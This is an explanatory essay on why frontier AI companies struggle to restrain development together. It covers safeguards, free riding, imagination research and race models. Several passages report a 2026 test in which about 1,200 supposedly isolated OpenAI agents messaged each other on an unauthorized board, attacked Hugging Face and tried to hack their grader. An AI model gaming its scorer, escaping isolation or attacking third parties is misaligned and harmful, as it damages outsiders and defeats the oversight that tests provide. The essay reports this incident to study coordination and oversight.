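# Why collective restraint on AI is hard: common-sense safeguards and the pull of profit

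## What would it mean to hold AI back together?

A handful of frontier companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, build the most capable AI models. They compete hard, and researchers, executives and politicians disagree about whether and how to slow this competition. Collective restraint would mean that several rivals each do less, or move more slowly, than they could, on the understanding that the others will too. One claim is that people find it easier to imagine robots going rogue than humanity agreeing on sensible limits to AI, because the profit motive works against such limits.

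The claim is partly about which future people can imagine, and partly about what keeps them from agreeing on limits even when they want them. Someone can believe in these obstacles without believing that machines will go rogue. GZERO Media, in *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t*, called the argument for how AI would destroy the world "vague", and then rated the hope for regulation as "not much". Bode (2026), in *AI Doomsday Panic Is Completely Out Of Control*, thinks the two are connected, because the press's obsession with doomsday draws attention away from public regulators who no longer function. If he is right, vivid pictures of rogue machines are themselves one of the obstacles to agreeing on limits.

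The obstacles would exist whatever anyone imagined. The textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) lists them as "risk amplifiers", separately from the ways in which AI does harm. These include competitive pressure to deploy systems before adequate testing, corporate indifference to known risks when profits are at stake, and failures of coordination among people who all agree on the problem. Profit is only one item on the list, so the word "because" in the claim is a guess about which obstacle matters most, and it could be wrong.

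### From a safety test to a ban

Much of the disagreement over holding AI back comes from people having different measures in mind, ranging from steps companies already take to measures that would put their executives in prison.

Testing and audits are the mildest restraints. A tester looks for dangerous abilities in a model, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon. An auditor checks whether a company's staff follow the safety practices they describe. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, want outsiders to audit the leading companies rigorously. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, observes that the major companies already test their models before release, but doubts that the tests constrain them.

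Incident reporting requires more, since a company has to tell outsiders about its own failures. The European Union's AI Act contains such a duty, though its wording is not entirely clear. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* argues that a regulator who relied only on the Act's definition of an incident, which is tailored to AI systems, would risk defeating the purpose of the duty.

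Another option is to set conditions on release. Their strictness depends on who can block a release and what happens if a review misses its deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a proposed framework centred on a mandatory test by CAISI, the US government's centre for evaluating AI models. CAISI could not block a release, and if it missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway. The requirement would therefore constrain companies only to the extent that CAISI had enough staff to keep up. The United States may already have a stronger version without any written rule. According to ARI (2026), an advocacy group for AI regulation, the Trump administration regularly prevents releases of frontier models on unspecified criteria.

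Pacing goes further. It means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, did much to popularize the term. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) insists that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports a small example: Anthropic has delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a vast body of data.

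A stronger measure is to halt only one line of research. The usual candidate is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems. Amodei proposes slowing this research rather than halting it. After a company finishes a powerful new model, it would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using that model to develop the next one, and regulators could extend the wait. Andrew Yoon of the AI safety nonprofit CivAI considers these waits too short. He said in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* that nothing in the proposal would stop progress from accelerating dramatically.

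The strongest measure is a ban. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, two progressive US lawmakers, introduced a bill for one in September 2026. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* would forbid anyone to develop or deploy AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause other advanced AI development until a new federal agency had clear rules in place. People who broke the law could get up to 20 years in prison, and companies that did so would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty".

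This ordering is rough, because how much a measure burdens a company depends more on its details than on its name. A release test that took regulators six months would slow a company far more than a two-week wait between models, even though testing sounds milder than a speed limit.

### What counts as common sense

The term "common-sense safeguards" usually refers to the lower part of this range: testing before release, outside audits, incident reports, and a power to stop an unsafe product. Supporters argue that other risky industries are already subject to all four. Nick Reese, a former technology policy director at the US Department of Homeland Security, compared AI with airlines in ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026): "We don’t tolerate commercial airline crashes, but we do tolerate significant AI failures."

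A new airliner cannot carry passengers until a regulator has certified its design. When one crashes, independent investigators look for the cause and publish what they find. Regulators can also ground every aircraft of a type, as authorities around the world did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019 after two crashes. Medicine is stricter in that a drug company needs permission before it first tests a new compound on people. The company then has to show in trials that the drug's benefits outweigh its harms before selling it, and must report serious side effects afterward.

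Frontier AI has some of this, mostly in company policies and a few young laws. The columnist Jonathan Cook (*Super-intelligent AI won't kill us*) writes that no government agency is responsible for investigating AI incidents the way one would investigate a plane crash or an explosion at a chemical plant. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the safety frameworks that twelve AI companies published after a 2024 summit in Seoul, using 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in other high-risk industries.

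Amodei makes the same comparison in his June 2026 essay, *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He proposes that frontier models, like airplanes, should go through technical testing and auditing, and that the authorities should block or reverse a release that fails. The physicist Max Tegmark went a little further in testimony to Canadian parliamentarians, available on openparliament.ca. He said that companies in other powerful industries have to demonstrate to independent, government-appointed experts that the benefits outweigh the harms, and that AI companies should have to do the same.

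How modest Tegmark's version is depends on whether anyone can meet the burden of proof. Engineers know a great deal about why wings fail, but Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argue that scientists and regulators have no reliable way to determine what dangers an AI model may pose later. They conclude, in an essay also reported by Common Dreams, that case-by-case approval is bound to fail. If they are right, a regulator who applied the drug rule honestly would have to refuse the most advanced models, and the ordinary safeguard would work as a ban. If the regulator approved them anyway, it would be handing out what Westover and Sheffield call "a stamp of approval" while companies carried on dangerously.

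The comparison with aviation is also imperfect because aviation rules mostly protect passengers on aircraft already in service, while AI can cause harm before it is released. In the summer of 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hack the grader scoring their performance. This happened during a test, before any customer was involved, so a rule about releases would have come too late. The permission a drug company needs before its first human trial is a closer match. Amodei's proposals of November 2026 include a similar step, a risk assessment before a company trains an advanced model or uses it internally.

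The label "common-sense" can cover very different policies. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* reports that Sanders and Casar describe even their ban as "commonsense". Someone who says that everyone agrees on common-sense limits may be counting people who want audits together with people who want prison terms.

### Who would have to act

Collective restraint would first need the frontier companies, and the Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five, few enough to meet in one room. Their investors would also have to accept delay. Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026, and before the sale it repeatedly warned investors that it would have to balance safety against its commercial interests, as the Greek business paper Οικονομικός Ταχυδρόμος reported in *Anthropic* (2026). Suppliers of advanced chips matter too,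 because nobody can train a frontier model without their product. Governments can therefore use chips as a point of control, and Amodei, for one, wants to keep the most advanced chips and the equipment for making them out of China, as The Indian Express recounts in *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*.

Only governments can compel anyone to hold AI back, and the two that matter most are the United States and China. The Irish Times' *Why the world must agree to regulate AI* (2026) said that the United States had decided not to regulate the race among its own businesses, and that neither country was trying to control the race between them.

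Freely downloadable models, known as open-weight models, are harder to restrain than models a company runs on its own computers. The company can switch its model off, but nobody can switch off an open-weight model once thousands of people have copies, so any condition on release has to take effect before publication. Makers of open-weight models also have reason to suspect everyone else's motives. Commenters on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, read Amodei's June essay as propaganda for regulatory capture, in which regulated firms shape the rules for their own benefit. They thought the target was open-source competitors. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a statement that "Anthropic has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". A testing rule could still burden a small developer more than a large one, even if nobody intended it to.

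### Externalities, free riders and proof

These actors would need to move together partly because of externalities, which are costs of an action that fall on people other than the one who decides on it. OpenAI decided how to run the test in which its agents went astray, and Hugging Face had to deal with the break-in. Amodei concedes that nobody got hurt and that the economic damage was minimal, but he worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over many more machines and do hundreds of billions of dollars' worth of damage. This is just one executive's forecast, but if it came true, the company responsible would bear a small fraction of the loss. A company that counts only its own losses will run more risk than the public would choose.

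Free riding means benefiting from others' restraint without restraining oneself. Suppose four of the five frontier companies each delay their next model by six weeks and publish what they learn about making models safe. The fifth keeps training, so it gains six weeks on the others and can still use their findings.

Verification is how outsiders or rivals check that someone is keeping a promise of restraint. Anthropic says it will try waiting 14 days before using a new model to work on the next one, but OpenAI can't see from the outside whether Anthropic waits. Amodei proposes embedded evaluators, independent assessors who work inside the company with access like an employee's, including an office, badge and laptop. He cites the precedent of bank supervisors, some of whom work alongside the staff of the banks they oversee. Anthropic has begun to work with such evaluators. Zvi reports that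 their access so far falls short of what was promised, partly because even companies with no misconduct to hide have intellectual property to protect.

### One company, an agreement or a law

Anthropic is delaying on its own, so it needed nobody's consent and can end the delay at will. Amodei wants the law to impose a wait of 60 to 90 days on every frontier company, and Anthropic is trying only 14. He may have several reasons, but an obvious one is that a company loses far more by waiting when its rivals do not wait too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described the same bind in July. Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that more than 1,200 employees of frontier companies asked the US government that month for help in building the tools for a slowdown. A delay to one model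 also does not show that a company is going slower overall. In early November, ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) reported an outside group's finding that Anthropic was developing its systems twice as quickly as in the year before.

Restraint by agreement depends on each company keeping its promises because the others keep theirs. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 proposal, would have had frontier companies coordinate pauses based on tests for dangerous capabilities. It cited a survey of 51 experts, of whom 98% agreed that the companies should run such tests and 93% that they should pause development if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. Actually pausing is much harder than agreeing that companies should. A modest agreement between companies began to form in September 2026, when OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said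 his company would match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators. Anything more ambitious may conflict with competition law, which generally restricts rivals from agreeing to produce less. Amodei expects that some forms of coordination will need government support. Altman said OpenAI did not have to wait for an antitrust exemption to address safety.

Unlike an agreement, a law also binds companies that don't want to join, so if the authorities enforce it, no company can free ride within the country's borders. But laws take time to pass. Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the sentient tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a full day to say hello. The Sanders and Casar bill was unlikely to pass Congress when its sponsors unveiled it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

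A country's laws also apply only within its borders. An American speed limit would slow American companies but not their Chinese rivals, and no authority above the two governments can hold both to the same limit. States would have to agree to restrain themselves, and they would face the same problems with free riding and verification that companies do. Amodei thinks governments could most easily agree to ban a few plainly dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. He expects agreement on common tests before release to be harder, and agreement on a speed limit for recursive self-improvement to be harder still. He models the speed limit on the Cold War treaties that capped the number of missiles on each side but left both with a deterrent.

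## Are rogue machines really easier to imagine than agreed rules?

The claim that rogue machines are easier to imagine than limits on AI adapts a saying by the American Marxist literary critic Fredric Jameson, that people find it easier to imagine the end of the world than the end of capitalism. *Fredric Jameson's capitalist horror show* (Hatherley, 2024) traces two versions. In *The Seeds of Time* (1994), Jameson wrote that people could more easily picture the ruin of the earth and of nature than the breakdown of late capitalism. He shortened the line for a 2003 essay and credited it to "someone", though it was his own. Many readers have since credited it to Slavoj Žižek or Mark Fisher, two other critics of capitalism.

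Jameson was commenting on culture and had not measured what anyone could imagine. He wonders in the rest of the 1994 sentence whether the cause is "some weakness in our imaginations", as quoted by O'Toole (2019) in *quote*, a message to a mailing list about American English. In 2003, Jameson added that people might now be imagining capitalism by imagining the end of the world.

Agreed rules for AI are much easier to imagine than the end of capitalism, the subject of Jameson's saying. Airlines make money under strict safety rules, so people can picture audits and release tests for AI companies without picturing an economy without profit. Even if Jameson was right about capitalism, his saying therefore gives little support to the claim that rogue machines are easier to imagine than agreed rules.

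### A machine that resembles a company

The science fiction writer Ted Chiang (2017) connected the saying to AI in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*. He starts with Elon Musk's example of a strawberry-picking machine that keeps redesigning itself to pick more, until it covers the whole earth in strawberry fields and destroys civilization as a side effect. Chiang thought this sounded like a technology startup, which wants to grow exponentially and wipe out its competitors. He suggested that technologists believe the story because they are used to companies that behave this way.

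The machine in the story lacks what Chiang calls insight, the ability to step back and ask whether what you are doing is a good idea. He argues that companies lack it too, because the market does not reward managers for using the insight they have. He also likens the superintelligence people fear, which they assume nobody could switch off, to internet companies, which had spent two decades almost free of regulation.

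Chiang rejected the suspicion that technology companies spread these fears to distract the public from their own conduct, since Mark Zuckerberg had a great deal to distract people from and yet was complacent about AI. Chiang thought the fears were probably sincere, but that they came from technologists' inability to see moderation as a virtue. He also said that designing a friendly superintelligence is "simply more fun to think about than the problem of industry regulation", just as planning for a zombie apocalypse is more fun than working out how to limit global warming.

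The psychiatrist Scott Alexander replied on his blog, Slate Star Codex, in *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He accepts that companies and superintelligent machines are alike because both are optimizers, which relentlessly pursue one goal and neglect everything else people value. But he objects to treating the likeness as a reason to think the machines are not a real danger. Stars resemble fusion power plants, he points out, but nobody concludes from this that fusion power plants can never exist.

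Alexander also thinks it is too easy to accuse people of projecting their own faults onto machines. He parodies the accusation by applying it to Einstein, a superstar who helped physics departments suck up resources and therefore imagined stars that suck in everything around them. Black holes are real, whatever Einstein's reasons for imagining them. Alexander adds that Chiang has the history wrong, because the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the worry about superintelligence before Silicon Valley's billionaires took it up.

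Alexander is right that the reason someone believes in a danger does not settle whether the danger is real. Several of his readers answered that Chiang was mainly writing about capitalism, and that a warning about companies doesn't depend on machines being safe. That is a fair reading of most of the essay, though Chiang does say that sincere fears need not reflect a real threat. The two writers also agree on a point that matters for collective restraint, which is that a company full of people who know better can still carry on as before. Alexander's example is Facebook, whose staff know that people value offline friendships but whose incentives give it no reason to act on that knowledge.

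When a reader pressed him, Alexander said he would answer a direct argument about AI if Chiang ever made one. Chiang later did, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show*. He argued that an intelligence explosion, in which programs design better versions of themselves without end, looks less plausible the more closely one examines its assumptions. Amodei's proposed speed limit suggests that at least one company head takes a form of this idea seriously. Such self-improvement could still level off, and Chiang's doubts were about improvement that continues without end.

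In *Technological Futures* (Chiang and Kurant, 2024), the artist Agnieszka Kurant asks Chiang about people's inability to imagine a future better than the present. He cites Jameson's saying along with the novelist Ursula Le Guin's remark that capitalism's power seems inescapable, but so did the divine right of kings. Chiang suspects that for much of history people could imagine the end of the world more easily than the end of that doctrine, but the doctrine did end.

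Le Guin's remark is a good answer to anyone who thinks that what people cannot imagine cannot happen, but it doesn't mean the change is likely or will come soon enough. Kings took centuries to lose their claim to rule by divine right, while a waiting period between AI models would last weeks or months. In the same conversation, Chiang mentions a much quicker case, in which Hollywood's writers' and actors' unions won significant restrictions on generative AI, including a rule that studios must get an actor's permission before using their likeness in a digital performance. The unions could stop film production by going on strike, but the public has no comparable leverage over frontier companies.

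### A god-machine, but no agreement

In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022), a researcher who studies the future of AI, accuses specialists in AI safety of a similar failure of imagination. She sketches a conversation she felt she had been hearing for years. Some people fear that AI might kill everyone, so they set out to prevent it by designing a perfectly good, godlike AI. After a decade and a half they give up. Someone asks whether they should try to stop others from building the dangerous AI. They reply that this would mean coordinating numerous people, and that although they are arrogant enough to think they might build a "god-machine", they "aren't delusional".

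Grace was not sure that anyone should try to slow AI down, but she thought "probably" was the natural first guess and that the idea deserved a good deal of thought before anyone dismissed it. She complained that people in AI safety applied a double standard, responding with enormous effort when a technical problem looked enormous but giving up on coordination because it looked hard.

Building a safe machine, like reaching an agreement, depends on what everyone else does. An agreement can fail if one important party refuses to join. A single talented team might solve a technical problem, which is a reason to treat the two differently, but Grace points out that the team would also have to finish its safe machine before anyone else in the world built a dangerous one.

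She also thinks people have the wrong picture of coordination. She suspects that when they hear "slow down AI", they imagine either terrorism or an implausibly utopian global agreement. Coordination can be more ordinary than that: researchers can decline to work on certain projects, funders can move their money to other research, and companies can decide in advance what they will do if a model shows a particular danger. Some coordination needs no agreement. Many people find Victorian clothes beautiful, for example, but almost nobody wears them in the street because it would now be odd.

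The example of clothes shows that coordination can work without a treaty or a central authority, but not that it can survive when someone stands to gain billions of dollars by breaking it. Grace replies that economic forces are weaker than people assume, and she lists valuable technologies that the world has held back. She believes people who worry about AI tend to treat any force above zero as unlimited. They count a delay as worthless if it cannot last forever, and they assume that nothing could discourage a dangerous project if there is money in it.

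Grace was describing the people around her, and she admits she has only a "one-person window" on a large community. Her account may also be out of date, because many employees of frontier companies signed the July 2026 request for help with a slowdown.

### Why an easy picture can mislead

People often judge how likely something is by how easily they can imagine it, a mental shortcut psychologists call the availability heuristic. In *The Simulation Heuristic*, Kahneman and Tversky (1981) distinguish remembering examples of an event from constructing a story in which it happens. They suggest that people construct such a story by running something like a simulation in their heads, and judge an outcome likely if the story reaches it easily.

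In one of their examples, two travelers, Mr. Crane and Mr. Tees, share a car to the airport and arrive 30 minutes after both their flights were due to leave. Mr. Crane's flight left on time, but Mr. Tees's left late, just five minutes before they arrived. Both men expected to miss their planes, and both did, but 96% of the students who answered said that Mr. Tees would be more upset. It is easier to imagine him arriving five minutes sooner than Mr. Crane arriving 30 minutes sooner.

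Kahneman and Tversky then studied how people change a story in their minds. They told students about a Mr. Jones, who dies when a truck hits his car at a junction, and asked how his family would complete the thought "if only". In one version, which 62 students read, he had taken an unusual route home; 33 answers changed the route and only 2 changed the time he left work. In the other version, which 61 students read, he had left work early; 16 answers changed the time and 8 changed the route. The students tended to replace unusual events with normal ones. Nobody suggested that he could have reached the junction two or three seconds earlier, though that would have saved him.

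The researchers compared this to skiing, where returning from an exception to normal is as easy as going downhill and introducing an exception is as hard as going uphill. A story about a rogue machine can be mostly downhill, since companies already build powerful systems and give them tasks, and each new step resembles the last. Two rival governments accepting inspectors would be an exception to how they normally behave, so it may feel harder to imagine. The experiments did not cover AI, so applying their results to it is a guess.

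Kahneman and Tversky also suggested that people favor stories in which dramatic events cause change, and underestimate outcomes that result from slow, incremental changes. People may also underestimate something that could happen in many ways if each way is unlikely. Both tendencies would make people underestimate the chance of regulation, which usually takes years of hearings, drafts and lawsuits and could arrive by several routes. But Kahneman and Tversky offered these ideas as hypotheses and noted that research was lacking. They also expected people to be too optimistic about plans, because each step looks plausible and people can easily forget that any one of them might fail. Someone with a detailed plan for an AI treaty could therefore overrate its chances.

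There is better evidence that imagining an event makes it seem more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, asked 97 undergraduates to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Students who imagined Carter winning rated his victory as more likely than students who imagined Ford winning. In a second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major postseason game, but imagining made no such difference to predictions of the team's record. Asking some students to explain the imagined event as well did not strengthen the effect.

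The effect can also go the other way. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease* (2012; first published in 1985), Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues told students about a disease that was supposedly spreading on campus. Some students read about symptoms that are easy to picture, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others about symptoms that are hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Compared with only reading about the symptoms, imagining the easy ones made students think they were more likely to catch the disease, while trying to imagine the hard ones made them think it was less likely.

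This result may apply to AI. Like an inflamed liver, "international governance" is hard for most people to picture, and trying to picture it could make it seem more remote. An embedded evaluator with a badge and a laptop is much easier to picture. The way advocates describe a rule might therefore affect whether people think it could happen, even if the rule stays the same.

How easily people can imagine something can also affect serious decisions. In two experiments reported in *Thinking About Low-Probability Events*, mock jurors considered the case of a murder defendant who claimed that a DNA match was a coincidence. The jurors gave the claim more weight when they could easily imagine other people whose DNA would also match.

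People can also underestimate dangers they have heard about. A teaching chapter by Kitzmann and Mistele in *The Availability Heuristic* describes research by Robert Kates on flood control in the 1960s. Managers prepared for floods as large as those they had recently experienced and had trouble imagining anything worse. An AI catastrophe would be unprecedented, so people might underestimate it for the same reason, even if they have seen many films about one.

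### The advantage of a villain

Fiction has given people a lot of practice in imagining rogue machines. A machine that turns on its makers, as Skynet does in the *Terminator* films, gives a story a villain, a chase and a final battle. A treaty is harder to dramatize because it involves meetings and inspections, and if it works, the disaster never happens. Some stories are about impersonal systems, but it takes longer to explain why five companies with sensible employees cannot all slow down than to make an audience fear a killer robot.

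Fiction can influence what people believe about the real world. Kitzmann and Mistele describe a 2010 experiment in which Karyn Riddle assigned students to watch different television programs. The students who saw the most vivid violence gave significantly higher estimates of crime and police immorality. But the students already knew that crime was real. Films about rogue AI may have less effect on viewers who regard the premise as fantasy.

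Writers can also make institutions vivid if they supply enough detail. Jameson admired Kim Stanley Robinson's Mars trilogy, and Hatherley says its dense passages about socialist science on Mars make its utopia believable. Chiang told Kurant that Robinson, in a later novel, proposed a monetary system that would make it expensive to release carbon and profitable to keep it in the ground. These books about institutions have found plenty of readers.

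Stories about rogue machines might even help get rules adopted. Grace includes science fiction about the dangers of AI among her ways to slow it down, and believes such fiction has helped repeatedly in the past. Bode's view that fear of doomsday draws attention away from failing regulators implies the opposite. Both could be right about different audiences, since fear might lead some people to demand a law and others to decide that the situation is hopeless.

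### What surveys can and cannot settle

Pollsters have mostly asked people how worried they are about AI, how likely they think a disaster is, and whom they trust to prevent it. These questions are related to how easily people can imagine something, but they don't measure it, because someone can picture a robot uprising in great detail and still think it will never happen.

Grace and her colleagues surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Depending on the question's wording, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction. The median estimates were between 5% and 10%. In a Monmouth University poll of Americans the same year, 55% were at least somewhat worried that AI could one day threaten humanity's existence.

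Trust in regulators is also mixed. The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 62% of American adults and 53% of AI experts had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate AI effectively. Pew's survey of 25 countries, published that October, was more hopeful. In the median country, 55% of adults trusted their own government to regulate AI effectively, with shares ranging from 22% in Greece to 89% in India. Rogue machines may therefore be easier to imagine than agreed rules in some countries but not in others.

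However, people can imagine rules without trusting them. A person might easily picture Congress passing an AI law and expect it to be useless. Many people who doubt their government's competence still tell pollsters they want it to regulate AI. The 55% who worry about extinction and the 62% who lack confidence in the government also aren't comparable, because the two polls measured different attitudes.

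No published study appears to have directly compared how easily people imagine the two outcomes. A test would not be hard to design. Researchers could adapt Carroll's approach by asking some people to imagine AI escaping human control and others to imagine governments enforcing a limit on it. Everyone would then rate how easy the task was and how likely both outcomes were. The descriptions would need to be equally detailed, since otherwise the study might only show that a vivid story is easier to imagine than a vague one.

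### What changed in 2026

These surveys came before the summer of 2026, when people got a real example of AI agents out of control, not just fictional ones. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face from July 11 to 13, during a test of their hacking abilities. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR concluded that they seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answers.

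Kahneman and Tversky distinguished between remembering cases and constructing them. Before July, anyone judging the chance of AI agents conspiring to break into a company had to construct a story about it, but now they can remember a case. That should make similar incidents seem more likely, and the change may be justified here because a real event, unlike a film, is evidence. The break-in is alarming, but it is weaker evidence about human extinction, because taking over the world would require much more than breaking into a company to learn how a test works.

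Restraint became easier to picture in the same year. Amodei called for a slower pace in September, and Altman agreed with him. Amodei's waiting periods were specific enough to mark on a calendar. Both men can describe a slower race and say they would prefer one, but their companies are still competing to build stronger models, so a lack of imagination cannot explain why they continue.

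## Why would a company go on when it would rather everyone slowed down?

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, a questioner asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he answered. Amodei said he would prefer that as well, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement". *Racing to Ruin*, a 2026 paper by the economists Fudenberg and Koh, starts from this exchange and examines why coordination is hard for people who say they want it.

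A company in this position might keep racing because it would do better by racing even if its rivals held back. In that case, someone has to change how much companies gain by racing. Or it might be glad to hold back alongside its rivals but doubt that they will. Then it may be enough for the companies to convince one another that they will hold back.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose two companies each decide whether to race or to hold back, and the winner gets a prize worth 100. The chance of a catastrophe is 2% if both hold, 12% if one races and 20% if both race. Companies that choose alike have a 50% chance each of winning. A lone racer has a 90% chance, which leaves 10% for the company that held back. A catastrophe wipes out the prize and also costs each company an amount L, the part of the harm that the people making the decision bear themselves. A company's expected payoff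 is then:

(1 − chance of catastrophe) × chance of winning × 100 − chance of catastrophe × L

For example, if both companies hold and L is 100, each can expect a payoff of 0.98 × 0.5 × 100 − 0.02 × 100 = 47. The other payoffs are calculated the same way.

| | L = 100 | L = 350 |
|---|---|---|
| Both hold | 47 each | 42 each |
| One races | 67.2 for the racer, −3.2 for the holder | 37.2 for the racer, −33.2 for the holder |
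| Both race | 20 each | −30 each |

When L is 100, a company does better by racing, whatever its rival does. If the rival holds, the company gets 67.2 by racing and 47 by holding. If the rival races, the company gets 20 by racing and loses 3.2 by holding. So both race and get 20 each, though each would have got 47 if both had held. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and promises don't solve it, because even a company that fully trusts its rival's promise to hold gains 20.2 by breaking its own.

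When L is 350, a company that expects its rival to hold does better by holding too, since it gains 42 by holding and 37.2 by racing. It races only if it expects the rival to race, because it then loses 30 by racing and 33.2 by holding. This is an assurance game, also called a stag hunt after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag together but are each tempted to run off after a hare. If both companies hold, neither has a reason to change. The same is true if both race, though each is then 72 worse off than if both had held.

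The game changes from one kind to the other at L = 302, where a company whose rival holds does equally well by racing or holding. It changes again at L = 390, above which holding is best whatever the rival does, so the companies need no agreement.

The danger of the technology and the size of the prize are the same in both columns of the table, which differ only in how much of the harm falls on the people deciding. Suppose the public would also lose 10,000 in a catastrophe. If both companies race instead of holding, the public's expected loss rises from 200 to 2,000, but the companies' payoffs don't include this loss.

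L can stay low even if the catastrophe would be enormous, because a company cannot lose more than it owns. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) point out in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that this limit may lead a company to give the worst outcomes too little weight. Executives also have their own lives at stake, which could make L very large for them. But the loss only influences people who believe it could happen. An executive who thinks catastrophe is a tenth as likely as in the example will act much as if L were a tenth as large.

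Axios called the frontier companies' situation "the classic prisoner's dilemma". Fudenberg and Koh think the remarks of Hassabis and Amodei suggest something closer to an assurance game, in which each company would slow down if its rivals did. But the remarks fit either game. Even in the prisoner's dilemma, both companies prefer 47 to 20, so both could sincerely call for a pause that bound everyone. To tell the games apart, one would have to see what a company did when it knew its rivals had stopped and it could secretly carry on.

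### More rivals and more information

The companies in the example can only race or hold, but the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) can choose how careful to be as they compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between zero and some maximum, and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins.

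The winner's safety level is its chance of success, so a winner with a safety level of 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing a disaster. Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 minus its enmity. Enmity is 0 for a team that doesn't mind which team succeeds, and 1 for a team that considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included. By giving up a little safety, a team improves its chance of winning by the same small amount however many rivals it has. The cost is a greater risk of disaster if it wins, but with n equally placed teams it wins only one time in n. The more teams there are, the less likely each is to pay for its own carelessness. Balancing the gain against the cost gives a safety level of

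maximum capability ÷ (enmity × number of teams)

or total safety if that comes to more than 1. When the maximum capability is 2 and enmity is 1, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | 0% | 60% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

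Extra information raises the danger because it lets teams see when a gamble is worthwhile. A team that knows only its own capability takes risks if it is weak. If everyone's capability is public, the leading team's choice depends on its lead over the runner-up. It can take full precautions if the lead is big enough, but if the runner-up is right behind, it cuts them almost to nothing to stay in front. Teams that don't know anyone's capability, including their own, can't react to a close race in this way.

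However, when enmity and the maximum capability are both low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's capability than to know only their own. Extra teams can also reduce the danger if each team knows only its own capability and the maximum is high. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat many rivals. With a maximum of 6 and enmity of one half, going from two teams to five lowers the chance of disaster from about 2% to 0.5%. Less enmity reduces the danger in every case. Halving it cuts the 42% in the table to 23%.

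In the model, teams race to a single finish line, choose their safety level once and can't respond to each other. This may poorly describe frontier companies, which release one AI system after another and watch what their rivals do. Askell and colleagues note that AI development could instead be a perpetual race to stay ahead. In that kind of race, a company can slow down when its rival does and speed up again if the rival cheats.

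### Two firms that can respond to each other

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, September 2026) studies such a race between two firms. Each firm chooses at every moment how fast to develop AI, from a complete pause to full speed, while safety advances at a fixed rate between those extremes. There is no danger while neither firm's capability exceeds the level that safety has reached. Once the leading firm passes that level, a disaster could strike at any time, and moving further beyond it can only increase the risk. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, each firm earns more as its own capability grows and less as its rival's grows.

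The paper compares two patterns. In the racing pattern, both firms go at full speed forever. In the pacing pattern, a leader that is level with safety slows to the speed at which safety advances, and the follower races until it catches up. From then on, both firms advance together at that speed. A leader slightly ahead of safety pauses before it starts pacing, and may race a bit longer before it pauses. If safety is too far behind, the leader never slows down, because it would lose too much by waiting.

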